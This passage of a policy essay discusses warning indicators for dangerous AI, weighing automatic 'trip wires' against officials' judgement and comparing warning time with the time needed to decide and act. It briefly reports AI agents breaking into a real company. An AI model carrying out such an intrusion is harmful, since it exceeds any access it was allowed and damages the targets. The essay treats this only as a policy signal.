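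Even a clear sign doesn't guarantee a response. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that leading models were well below expert level on FrontierMath and had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. In July, AI agents broke into a real company, and by September the best models scored 94 percent on FrontierMath. Sarma and colleagues had deliberately attached no automatic response to these indicators. They warn against "trip wires" because AI has passed many milestones without dramatic policy changes, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee.

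The same history could support the opposite conclusion. If officials tend to ignore milestones, they may need to commit to a response beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to make small steps automatic and leave large ones to officials' judgement. For example, when a model passes a two-week test, a named official might have to retest the grid's defences within 30 days and report to a minister. Shutting down a data centre or mobilising an army would still require a separate decision.

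Any such arrangement has to fit into the time available:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Just deciding on MRAPs took more than two years. An AI trigger that fired one doubling before a model became dangerous would give 3.6 months of warning, and the Pentagon's committee has to meet only once every three months. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says governments have to develop tools for handling crises long before they need them. Replacing a grid's control systems takes years, so that work has to start before any trigger fires. A trigger is useful for actions a government can take in weeks, such as disconnecting a network that engineers have already prepared to run on its own.
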